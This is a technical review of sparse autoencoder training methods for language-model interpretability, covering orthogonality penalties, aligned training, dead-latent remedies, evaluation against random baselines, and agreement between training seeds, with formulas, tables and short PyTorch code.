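The composition column uses a method that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many latents split into interpretable combinations. The composition score is the share of the decoder vectors' variance that the second SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues could rebuild a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" from two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles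 in general.

The lower composition scores are weaker evidence than the lower absorption. Decoder vectors that share fewer directions are harder to rebuild from common parts, whatever they represent, so even a dictionary of random vectors would score well. Absorption depends on whether latents fire on the right words, which the penalty doesn't control directly.

#### Penalising every pair

Miller and colleagues penalise the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of decoder vectors:

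$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

They calculate the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step to save compute, so any given pair is included only about once in 4,100 steps. Squaring also makes the penalty as large for opposite vectors as for identical ones. OrtSAE doesn't penalise opposite vectors, which is an advantage because Sun and colleagues found useful pairs of opposite latents.

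Miller and colleagues wanted to change one concept without disturbing others. They took a public TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and finetuned it on maths problems. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and finetuned the language model around it. In 3,960 test cases, they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly.

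Their evidence on side effects is less clear. The swap changed the rest of the answer slightly less with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but it changed the rest more with the two weaker penalties. Because the language model adapted to the new decoder, we also can't tell from the experiment how well an almost orthogonal dictionary describes an unmodified model.

### Taking activations into account

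OrtSAE's penalty is the same whether two similar latents fire constantly or almost never. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, scale the penalty by how strongly the latents fire across a batch:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \rho_i^2 \left(\|F_i\| + \|F_{j(i)}\|\right)$$

Here $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder vector is most similar to $d_i$, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative. $F_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations on the batch, and $\|F_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

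Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in four inputs. If one latent represents it every time and its duplicate stays inactive, the L2 norms of their activations are 2 and 0. If each latent represents it in two of the inputs, both norms are 1.41, for a total of 2.83. An L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. C²R therefore discourages duplicate latents from splitting a feature's inputs between them, which neither an L1 penalty nor a unit inner product does.

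For absorption, the analysis by Jin and colleagues gives a more limited guarantee. Treating the overlap $\rho$ as fixed, they show that the norms discourage further absorption only when

$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the general feature's squared activations on inputs without the specific feature, and $B$ is the sum of the specific feature's squared activations. In Chanin's toy data, with rates of 20% and 5%, $A/B$ is 4 and the threshold is 1/3. Below it, the norms favour more absorption. In a trained SAE, Jin and colleagues found a median $A/B$ of about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.1, and 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked were above their thresholds. The factor $\rho^2$ also pushes the decoder vectors apart, as OrtSAE does.

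Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs per method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 active latents. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the dead-latent figures come from a separate comparison on the same layer:

| Method | Absorption | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 4.61% |
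| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.90% |

Both penalties clearly reduce absorption, but the intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap. C²R also had less absorption than OrtSAE in five further comparisons, each with one run per method, which covered two other models, a deeper layer, more training data and a different dataset. These consistent results suggest that C²R has a real advantage, though probably a modest one. Adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052.

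The difference in dead latents is larger. Jin and colleagues suggest that a uniform penalty can push latents that rarely fire away from useful directions before they settle. Weighting the penalty by activation avoids this, because these latents then contribute little to it.

### When related features should overlap

To penalize decoder similarity is to assume that overlap is a fault. Muchane and colleagues build on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as a vector for "dog", $f_1$, plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, $f_2$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, a decoder vector for the whole concept, $f_1 + f_2$, has a cosine of 0.71 with $f_1$. It has a cosine of 0.5 with the vector for another breed, $f_1 + f_3$, where $f_3$ also has length 1 and is perpendicular to both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

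These overlaps are correct if we want one latent per whole concept. But $f_1 + f_2$ is also the decoder vector of a "corgi" latent that has fully absorbed "dog". A similarity penalty favours $f_2$ instead, so that the "dog" and "corgi" latents activate together on corgis and each adds its own part. This is good for detecting dogs, but steering with the "corgi" latent alone then adds only the difference between a corgi and dogs in general.

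The bi-orthogonality penalty doesn't force this choice, because encoder vectors can tilt to cancel the crosstalk between overlapping decoder vectors. It therefore interferes less with features that are similar, like the three kinds of base64, but it also fails to penalize absorption for the same reason. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose decoder vectors are moderately similar.

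*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead of penalising overlap. Its SAE restores the multi-step search that a linear encoder replaces, so each chosen latent explains something the previous one left out, even if their decoder vectors overlap. The design is meant to limit interference between levels of a hierarchy but allow it within a level. The drawback is that each input requires a sequence of encoding steps instead of a single pass.

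### Removing the decoder

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, goes further and drops reconstruction. The model is a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, and a lower output $f_j$ means a better match. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_j e^{-f_j} \;-\; \lambda_{var} \sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(f_j) \;+\; \lambda_{cor}\, \|\mathrm{Corr}(f) - I\|_F^2$$

The first term is low when at least one latent matches each input. A model that outputs zero everywhere minimises it without learning anything. The second term prevents this because it grows without limit as any latent's output becomes constant. The third term penalises correlations between latents.

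Oursland tested these terms with 64 latents on images of handwritten digits. With the first term alone, all 64 died. Adding the variance term kept all of them alive, but they were highly redundant, with squared correlations summing to 1,875 out of a possible 4,032. The correlation penalty cut this sum to 29. A linear classifier on the resulting latents recognised 93.4% of digits, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary SAE and about 92% for the raw pixels.

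This is very different from a dictionary for a language model. The images have 784 pixels, so 64 latents don't need to overlap at all. Without a decoder, the model also has no separate vector for steering. When Oursland used the transposed encoder as a decoder, the reconstruction error was more than five times that of the ordinary SAE.

Penalising correlation is also risky when one feature implies another. In Chanin's toy data, a faithful pair of latents fires on 25% and 5% of inputs, and the specific latent fires only where the general one does. Their correlation is 0.40. With full absorption, the general latent fires on only the remaining 20%, and the correlation is −0.11. The squared correlation falls from 0.16 to 0.01, so this penalty encourages absorption.

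### Costs and combination with a unit inner product

| Method | Added settings | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-orthogonality | One coefficient (0.1) | Full matrix of top-level latents, 1 GB for 16,384 |
| OrtSAE | Coefficient (0.25), number of chunks, how often to apply the penalty | 361 minutes with 8 chunks or 340 with 64, against 325 for BatchTopK, when applied every fifth step |
| Almost-orthogonal dictionary | Coefficient (up to 0.0001), sample size (1,024) | 8 hours on four GPUs for the SAE, 16 more for the language model |
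| C²R | Coefficient (5), chunk size, how often to apply the penalty | Slightly more than OrtSAE |
| Decoder-free model | Two coefficients (both 1) | Half the parameters of an ordinary SAE, plus a correlation matrix |

None of these papers tests its method with a unit inner product constraint. The constraint can't be applied to the decoder-free model, which has no decoder vectors. The other four methods are compatible with it because aligned training can compute the encoder from any nonzero decoder vectors.

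Fixing the diagonal would help bi-orthogonality most, because it stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the alignment scores. For larger dictionaries, the bi-orthogonality penalty would need chunking like OrtSAE's. It would also need decoder vectors of equal length, because rescaling two latents by different amounts changes their off-diagonal entries.

The encoder should have less crosstalk to cancel with OrtSAE or C²R. The earlier formula for a latent with one close neighbour, $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, gives an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.94 for BatchTopK and 0.99 for OrtSAE at their average overlaps on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. If aligned SAEs trained with a similarity penalty still had much lower cosines, crosstalk between close neighbours couldn't be the main reason for the tilt.

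## Testing reconstruction, dead latents and usefulness against baselines

Brzozowski and Chung found that aligned training, which fixes each latent's encoder–decoder inner product at 1, improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents. They trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 50 million tokens from the Pile for training and text from OpenWebText for evaluation; both are public text collections. They also trained the largest Gemma SAEs on 500 million tokens.

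Two SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty can have different L0s, so Brzozowski and Chung compare curves of quality against L0. For ReLU SAEs, the aligned curve was better on both models, for all three dictionary sizes and all four sparsity penalties. For TopK and BatchTopK, they claim an improvement only "in the low-sparsity regime", which seems to mean a low L0, judging by their use of the phrase elsewhere. At 500 million tokens, aligned training beat both their own standard SAE and the best public ones from SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests. Brzozowski and Chung give almost all of these results as plots, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

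### What the reconstruction scores measure

One of the two reconstruction scores is explained variance. The other is recovered cross-entropy, which measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with reconstructions in place of the real activations, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so $H_0$ is an easy baseline to beat. If the three losses are 3, 3.18 and 12, the score is 98%, even though the model's perplexity has risen by 20%. Gao and colleagues raised this objection about their own SAE, which had 16 million latents and scored 98.2%. GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

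Comparisons at matched L0 can also mislead. Anthropic found cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. A method that lowers L0 in this way can look better on a plot without improving reconstruction.

Dead latents complicate the comparison further. About 20% of the 4,096 latents in the standard ReLU SAEs were dead, leaving about 3,280 in use, while the aligned SAEs used nearly all 4,096. The aligned SAEs therefore had about 25% more working latents, and larger dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 implies, roughly, that 25% more latents lowers the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by about 4% at an L0 of 32 and 5% at 128. One could remove the difference by giving the standard SAE about 5,100 latents, so that about 4,100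 stay in use.

### Older remedies for dead latents

Brzozowski and Chung contrast their method with three remedies that act after a latent has died. The oldest is resampling, in which training stops periodically to restart dead latents in new directions. The choice of direction affects the result. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, the blog post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that random restarts recovered much less of the language model's performance than Bricken and colleagues' restarts, which aim at badly reconstructed inputs. It also recommends cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each restart and raising it again over 1,000 steps. Resampling is still in use, for example in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which combines it with TopK.

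Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, avoid the restarts. They pass the dead latents' values through an exponential instead of a ReLU, so each gets a gradient, and train the combined output to match the reconstruction error. Anthropic later reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the loss worse. By April 2024, Anthropic had stopped using both ghost gradients and resampling, because few of its latents died without them and neither improved the loss.

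The third remedy is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which asks dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \|(x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the sum of the decoder vectors of the highest-scoring dead latents, each multiplied by its value. For example, with the toy input (2.6, 0.8) and TopK with $k = 1$, latent 1 fires at 2 and reconstructs (2, 0), which leaves an error of (0.6, 0.8). If a dead latent has the decoder vector (0, 1) and a value of 0.5, too low for TopK to keep, then $\hat{e}$ is (0, 0.5) and the auxiliary loss is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The gradient raises the dead latent's value and tilts its decoder vector towards the error. After enough of these steps, the value can become high enough for TopK to keep, and the latent is no longer dead.

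*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives a typical configuration for the auxiliary loss. A latent counts as dead if it has not been among the top $k$ for 10 million activation vectors. Up to 256 dead latents contribute to the loss, which has a weight of 1/32. Only positive values contribute, so a latent with a negative value on every input still gets no gradient of its own. It might recover indirectly, because the loss also updates a bias that all latents share. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the method to transcoders that write to several layers by choosing the highest-scoring dead latents from all layers together.

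The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data with known features, found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, and more still in Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

### Did the baselines use any of them?

Brzozowski and Chung don't say whether their standard SAEs used any of these remedies. They built their code on the open library *dictionary learning*, whose documentation describes resampling as something the user has to turn on. The library's TopK trainer also has a setting for the auxiliary loss. The ReLU baselines therefore probably had no remedy, while the TopK and BatchTopK baselines may have had one. Even if they did, a threshold of 10 million tokens would have kept the auxiliary loss inactive for the first fifth of a 50-million-token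 run.

A dead-latent rate of 20% is high for such a small dictionary. Anthropic's SAEs used the same length-weighted penalty, and under 1% of their latents were dead even though their dictionaries had 131,072 latents or more. But Anthropic also trained on about 16 times as much data (200,000 steps of 4,096 inputs), used a learning rate a sixth as high, and initialised each encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Brzozowski and Chung don't describe how they initialised either kind of SAE. If only the aligned SAEs started with parallel encoder and decoder vectors, some of the improvement could come from the initialisation rather than the constraint.

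Other researchers' SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B also have few dead latents to eliminate. For their sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues used the same library with 500 million tokens and found that about 0.1% of latents were dead. Jin and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs had even fewer. So aligned training clearly reduces dead latents relative to the baselines in its own paper, and it may be simpler than an auxiliary loss, but nobody has shown that it does better than a good existing recipe.

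Aligned training kept its advantage in the 500-million-token run, which used ten times as much data. This partly answers the objection, since the result isn't only an effect of stopping early. Aligned training also did better on reconstruction than public SAEs trained by other people.

I also want to see how often the surviving latents fire. Brzozowski and Chung define a dead latent as one that never activates, so a latent that fires once in the evaluation data counts as alive. The rarely firing latents in SynthSAEBench, or in Anthropic's ultralow density cluster, could count as alive without being useful. A histogram of firing rates would show whether aligned training makes latents fire regularly or just often enough to count as alive.

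### Combining aligned training with p-annealing

Brzozowski and Chung also combined their method with p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training. At $p = 1$, an activation of 4 costs 16 times as much as an activation of 0.25. At $p = 0.1$, the costs are 1.15 and 0.87, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents. This reduces shrinkage, because making a strong activation slightly weaker no longer saves much.

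On Pythia 160M with 4,096 latents and three random seeds, p-annealing alone left only about 73% of latents alive, while the combination left nearly all alive. A likely reason is that p-annealing penalizes weak activations most steeply. At an activation of 0.01 and $p = 0.5$, the penalty's slope is five times that of L1, so it can easily push a latent to zero when that latent has only begun to learn a direction.

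The combination also explained more variance at most sparsity levels. However, p-annealing alone recovered slightly more cross-entropy at the highest sparsity levels, despite its dead latents. So more live latents and a better reconstruction score don't guarantee better text prediction.

### Removing a spurious correlation

To test whether the latents are useful, Brzozowski and Chung used SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test. Suppose we train a classifier to predict profession from an SAE's latents, but nearly all the nurses in the training data are women and nearly all the professors are men. The classifier will partly learn to detect gender. The test finds the latents that carry the gender signal, sets them to zero, and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession. Accuracy is high if the SAE represents gender in a few latents separate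 from those for profession, because zeroing them then removes little information about profession.

With 65,000 latents on Pythia, aligned training did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better at an L0 of 110 or below. Above that, aligned training was better, and the gap grew as L0 rose.

Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more as the SAE is "forced to be more selective about which features it activates". This explanation is backwards. Aligned training has its largest advantage at higher L0, where more latents fire on each input and the SAE is therefore less selective. The measurements may well be right, but they need a different explanation.

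### What the experiments leave out

The paper's abstract claims improvements on "the SAEBench benchmarks", but apart from reconstruction, the only SAEBench test the paper reports is spurious correlation removal. It gives no scores for sparse probing or steering. It gives interpretability scores only for standard SAEs, to show that the scores correlate with alignment, so we don't know whether constraining the weights makes latents easier to interpret.

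The paper's most important omission is absorption. A unit inner product doesn't prevent absorption, so a better curve of reconstruction against L0 could come with more of it. The paper also reports how much results vary from run to run only in the p-annealing comparison and the tests of agreement between seeds. No other group seems to have published a replication as of early December 2026.

### Better reconstruction can come from worse features

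Even a large, reliable gain in reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents are better. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with infinitely many latents, one of which fires on each input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure.

A milder version of this happens in ordinary SAEs when L0 is too low. Suppose the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common, and TopK keeps one latent. There are no biases. With the true features as decoder vectors, the SAE reconstructs the first two inputs perfectly and misses half of the third. Now tilt each decoder vector 22.5° towards the other, and use the same vectors for the encoder:

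| Input | Error with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Error with (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.15 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.15 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The wrong dictionary has the lower error. Every alignment score in it is 1, and the weights are tied, so neither constraint excludes it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) found the same effect in larger experiments. They generated data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at once. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together, but its squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 at the same L0. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the true features, and training moved it away from them. They conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity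 can lead researchers to reject a correct SAE.

Gains at low L0 are therefore the least convincing, and those seem to be the gains that aligned TopK and BatchTopK SAEs made. But the same point could make the Gemma result on spurious correlations more favourable to aligned training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for BatchTopK on that layer is about 200 to 250, with a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Standard training did slightly better at L0s well below this range, and aligned training was ahead at the estimated optimum. The dictionary sizes differ and the best L0 may depend on the method, so I'd treat this as a reason to test that range more carefully.

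### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

If an SAE with random features scores nearly as well as a trained one, a good score says little about whether the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training changes only the rest.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, so training can change only the decoder and the level at which each latent fires.
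- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these baselines alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. In their main comparison, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). The editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

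These figures don't all come from the same baseline. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160 and three seeds, the averages were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

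The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAEs on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all layers, models and baselines, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference isn't evidence that the two are equal. The abstract's word "match" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are still much smaller than one would hope.

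#### How random are the baselines?

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder SAE has a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score shows that an encoder can learn useful detectors even when the decoder vectors are random. The frozen-encoder SAE is the better control for testing random detectors, and it did worse. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.138 above chance, 62% of the trained SAE's margin of 0.221. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

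The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so each decoder vector can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature that training finds. By chance, the closest of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any decoder vector. This rules out a close match, but a decoder vector can still learn a substantial component of a feature.

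Their stricter versions partly address this objection. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 shrinks the largest free component to 0.31. This lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, a larger drop than in the two tests of usefulness, where probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

The editing test score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, so a baseline that matches them there is matching SAEs that barely beat making no edit.

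Modest gains on these scores from aligned training would mean little unless they were compared with the same baselines. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test spurious correlation removal, so we don't know how well a partly random SAE would do on it.

### Data with known features

Researchers can directly check whether an SAE recovers the features in artificial data, because they know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each input, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They then counted how many features had a close match among the decoder vectors.

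When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which zeroes activations below a learned threshold) recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

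These results show that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance without finding the features, but reconstruction may still be useful for comparing methods. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four methods on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. With 20 active latents, the methods ranked in the same order on explained variance and feature recovery, with TopK highest (0.897 and 0.644) and Matryoshka lowest (0.773 and 0.309). A constraint that improves reconstruction may well improve recovery too, but this has to be tested, since better reconstruction came with worse recovery at low L0.

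Success on artificial data may not carry over to language models either. TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma 2 2B, where partly random TopK SAEs were about as competitive as the other kinds.

The way the data are generated can determine which method performs better. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) compared two versions of the same inputs, one of which stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. When the researchers generated the features before the stretching, training on the unstretched version recovered them better, scoring 0.836 against 0.503 for the stretched version. When they generated the features in the stretched space, the unstretched version scored 0.482 and the stretched version 0.836. The two versions contained the same information in both cases. A constraint on encoder and decoder vectors could easily benefit from a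 similar match between method and data. For example, tied weights are ideal if all the artificial features are perpendicular.

### A test protocol for a new constraint

The following protocol would separate the effect of a constraint from the other differences described above.

1. Train a standard SAE, a standard SAE with tied initialisation and an auxiliary loss, a constrained SAE, and a constrained SAE with the same two additions. Use the same data in the same order, and spend equal effort on tuning each version.

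2. Compare them at matched L0, over a range that includes the best L0 for the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate this by projecting a batch of inputs onto every decoder vector and sorting the results. In a good dictionary, most latents are irrelevant to most inputs, so the projections well down the list should be small:

```python
def projection_score(x, W_dec, b_dec, n):
    D = W_dec / W_dec.norm(dim=0)
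    z = ((x - b_dec) @ D).flatten()
    return z.sort(descending=True).values[n * len(x)]
```

They set `n` to about half the number of latents and look for the L0 just above the point where the score rises sharply. The first line of the function matters for aligned SAEs because their decoder vectors can differ in length.

3. Match the number of live latents as well, by enlarging the dictionary of whichever SAE has more dead ones. Publish the distribution of firing rates along with the count.

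4. Train the three partly random baselines with the constraint in place. For aligned training, a frozen decoder is easy, because the encoder formula works with fixed decoder vectors. To freeze the encoder, swap the roles and compute each decoder vector from a free vector $y$ as $d = y + \frac{1 - e \cdot y}{\|e\|^2}\,e$. With tied weights, freezing one matrix freezes both.

5. Measure feature recovery on artificial data from more than one generating process. Include features that overlap strongly and features that appear only alongside a more general one, since these are the cases in which tying and aligned training should differ.

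6. Measure absorption at every L0, on the same SAEs that supply the reconstruction scores.

7. Use enough seeds for the size of the effect. In the table above, the trained SAE led the frozen decoder on probing by 0.029, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about eight seeds per method.

The cost of training is manageable. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* puts it at about $1.20 for six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 200 million tokens. At that rate, training four versions and three random baselines, each at five values of L0 with eight seeds per value, would cost about $56.

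## Testing whether the learned dictionary is the same across seeds

If training recovered the features that a language model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B by training SAEs with different seeds, which determine the random starting weights. Each SAE had 131,000 latents and was trained on the same data in the same order, but only about 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, the share was 42%.

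Additional runs recover the remaining latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher $k$ lowered the overlap between runs, and longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the model's features.

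### Matching the latents of two runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one run has no reason to resemble latent 5 in another. We have to match the latents before we can compare them. If the first run has decoder vectors $d_i$ and the second has $d'_j$, nearest-neighbour matching pairs each $d_i$ with its most similar vector in the second run, as MCS does, and averages the cosines:

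$$N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j\, \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

One-to-one matching lets each latent in the second run serve only once:

$$H = \frac{1}{m}\max_\pi \sum_i \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the two sets. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Many papers report distances, which are 1 minus these scores.

Three latents are enough to make the methods disagree. The rows below are the decoder vectors of the first run, the columns are those of the second, and the entries are cosines:

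| | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives cosines of 1, 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.93. It matches two latents in the first run to the same latent, (1, 0, 0), in the second. One-to-one matching pairs the second of these with (0, 1, 0) instead, so the cosines are 1, 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.87. At the usual threshold of 0.7, three latents are shared under nearest-neighbour matching and two under one-to-one matching. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from the second run, its mean is 0.87, because (0, 1, 0) has no close match in the first run.

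In PyTorch, with decoder vectors as columns and both matrices on the CPU:

```python
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def seed_agreement(D1, D2):
    D1 = D1.detach() / D1.detach().norm(dim=0)
    D2 = D2.detach() / D2.detach().norm(dim=0)
    C = D1.T @ D2
    rows, cols = linear_sum_assignment(C.numpy(), maximize=True)
    return C.max(dim=1).values.mean(), C[rows, cols].mean()
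```

In trained SAEs, the two methods usually give similar results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

Including the encoder can make a much larger difference. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both pair it with the same latent, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook applied this test to their SAEs for handwritten digits. With tied initialisation and unit-length decoder vectors, 48% of latents had a decoder vector with a close neighbour in another run, but only 1.7% passed the test.

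#### Reconciling 30% with 0.80

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M when latents are matched one-to-one across seeds. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, which is a share of latents rather than a mean similarity, and the 0.80 is calculated without the encoder. The Pythia dictionaries are also an eighth the size of the Llama ones, and their training settings were chosen to give the highest agreement.

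Agreement in these SAEs depended strongly on how often a latent fired. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. The mean for a whole dictionary therefore depends partly on how many rare latents the dictionary contains.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same inputs exactly with $k$ active latents, and within each dictionary, different sparse codes always give different outputs. If the inputs include a suitable set, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their vectors. The set in the theorem has

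$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

inputs. For 16 latents and $k = 3$, this is 940,800, but the matching experiment uses only 50,000 inputs. For a real SAE the number is astronomically large, and its reconstructions are never exact. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible, but it can't explain the agreement that Song and colleagues measured.

Agreement between runs can also be low when the learned features are right. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 known features. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs. They explain that several latents can represent the same feature equally well, and different runs learn different ones.

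### Archetypal SAEs and a shared starting point

Two runs can also agree because they started in the same place. This happened with archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed for vision models. The method picks reference points $c_1, \dots, c_r$ from the data, usually the centres of clusters, and makes every decoder vector a weighted average of them:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

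The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the reference points. For the points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the hull is the triangle with those corners, and equal weights on the first two give the decoder vector (1, 1). A relaxed version lets each decoder vector lie within $\delta$ of its weighted average.

Fel and colleagues reported more similar dictionaries across runs and attributed this to the constraint. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the distance between two runs' decoders was zero before training began, because the clustering gave the same centres every time and each decoder vector started exactly at one of them. The runs differed in their initial encoder weights and data order, but these differences could affect the decoder only through training.

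*Ablating Archetypes* uses this case to distinguish stability from stabilisation. Stability is agreement between two trained dictionaries, which we can get by starting both runs from the same weights. Stabilisation is the convergence of runs that started from different weights, which is evidence that the data determine the dictionary. We have to plot the distance between runs throughout training to see stabilisation.

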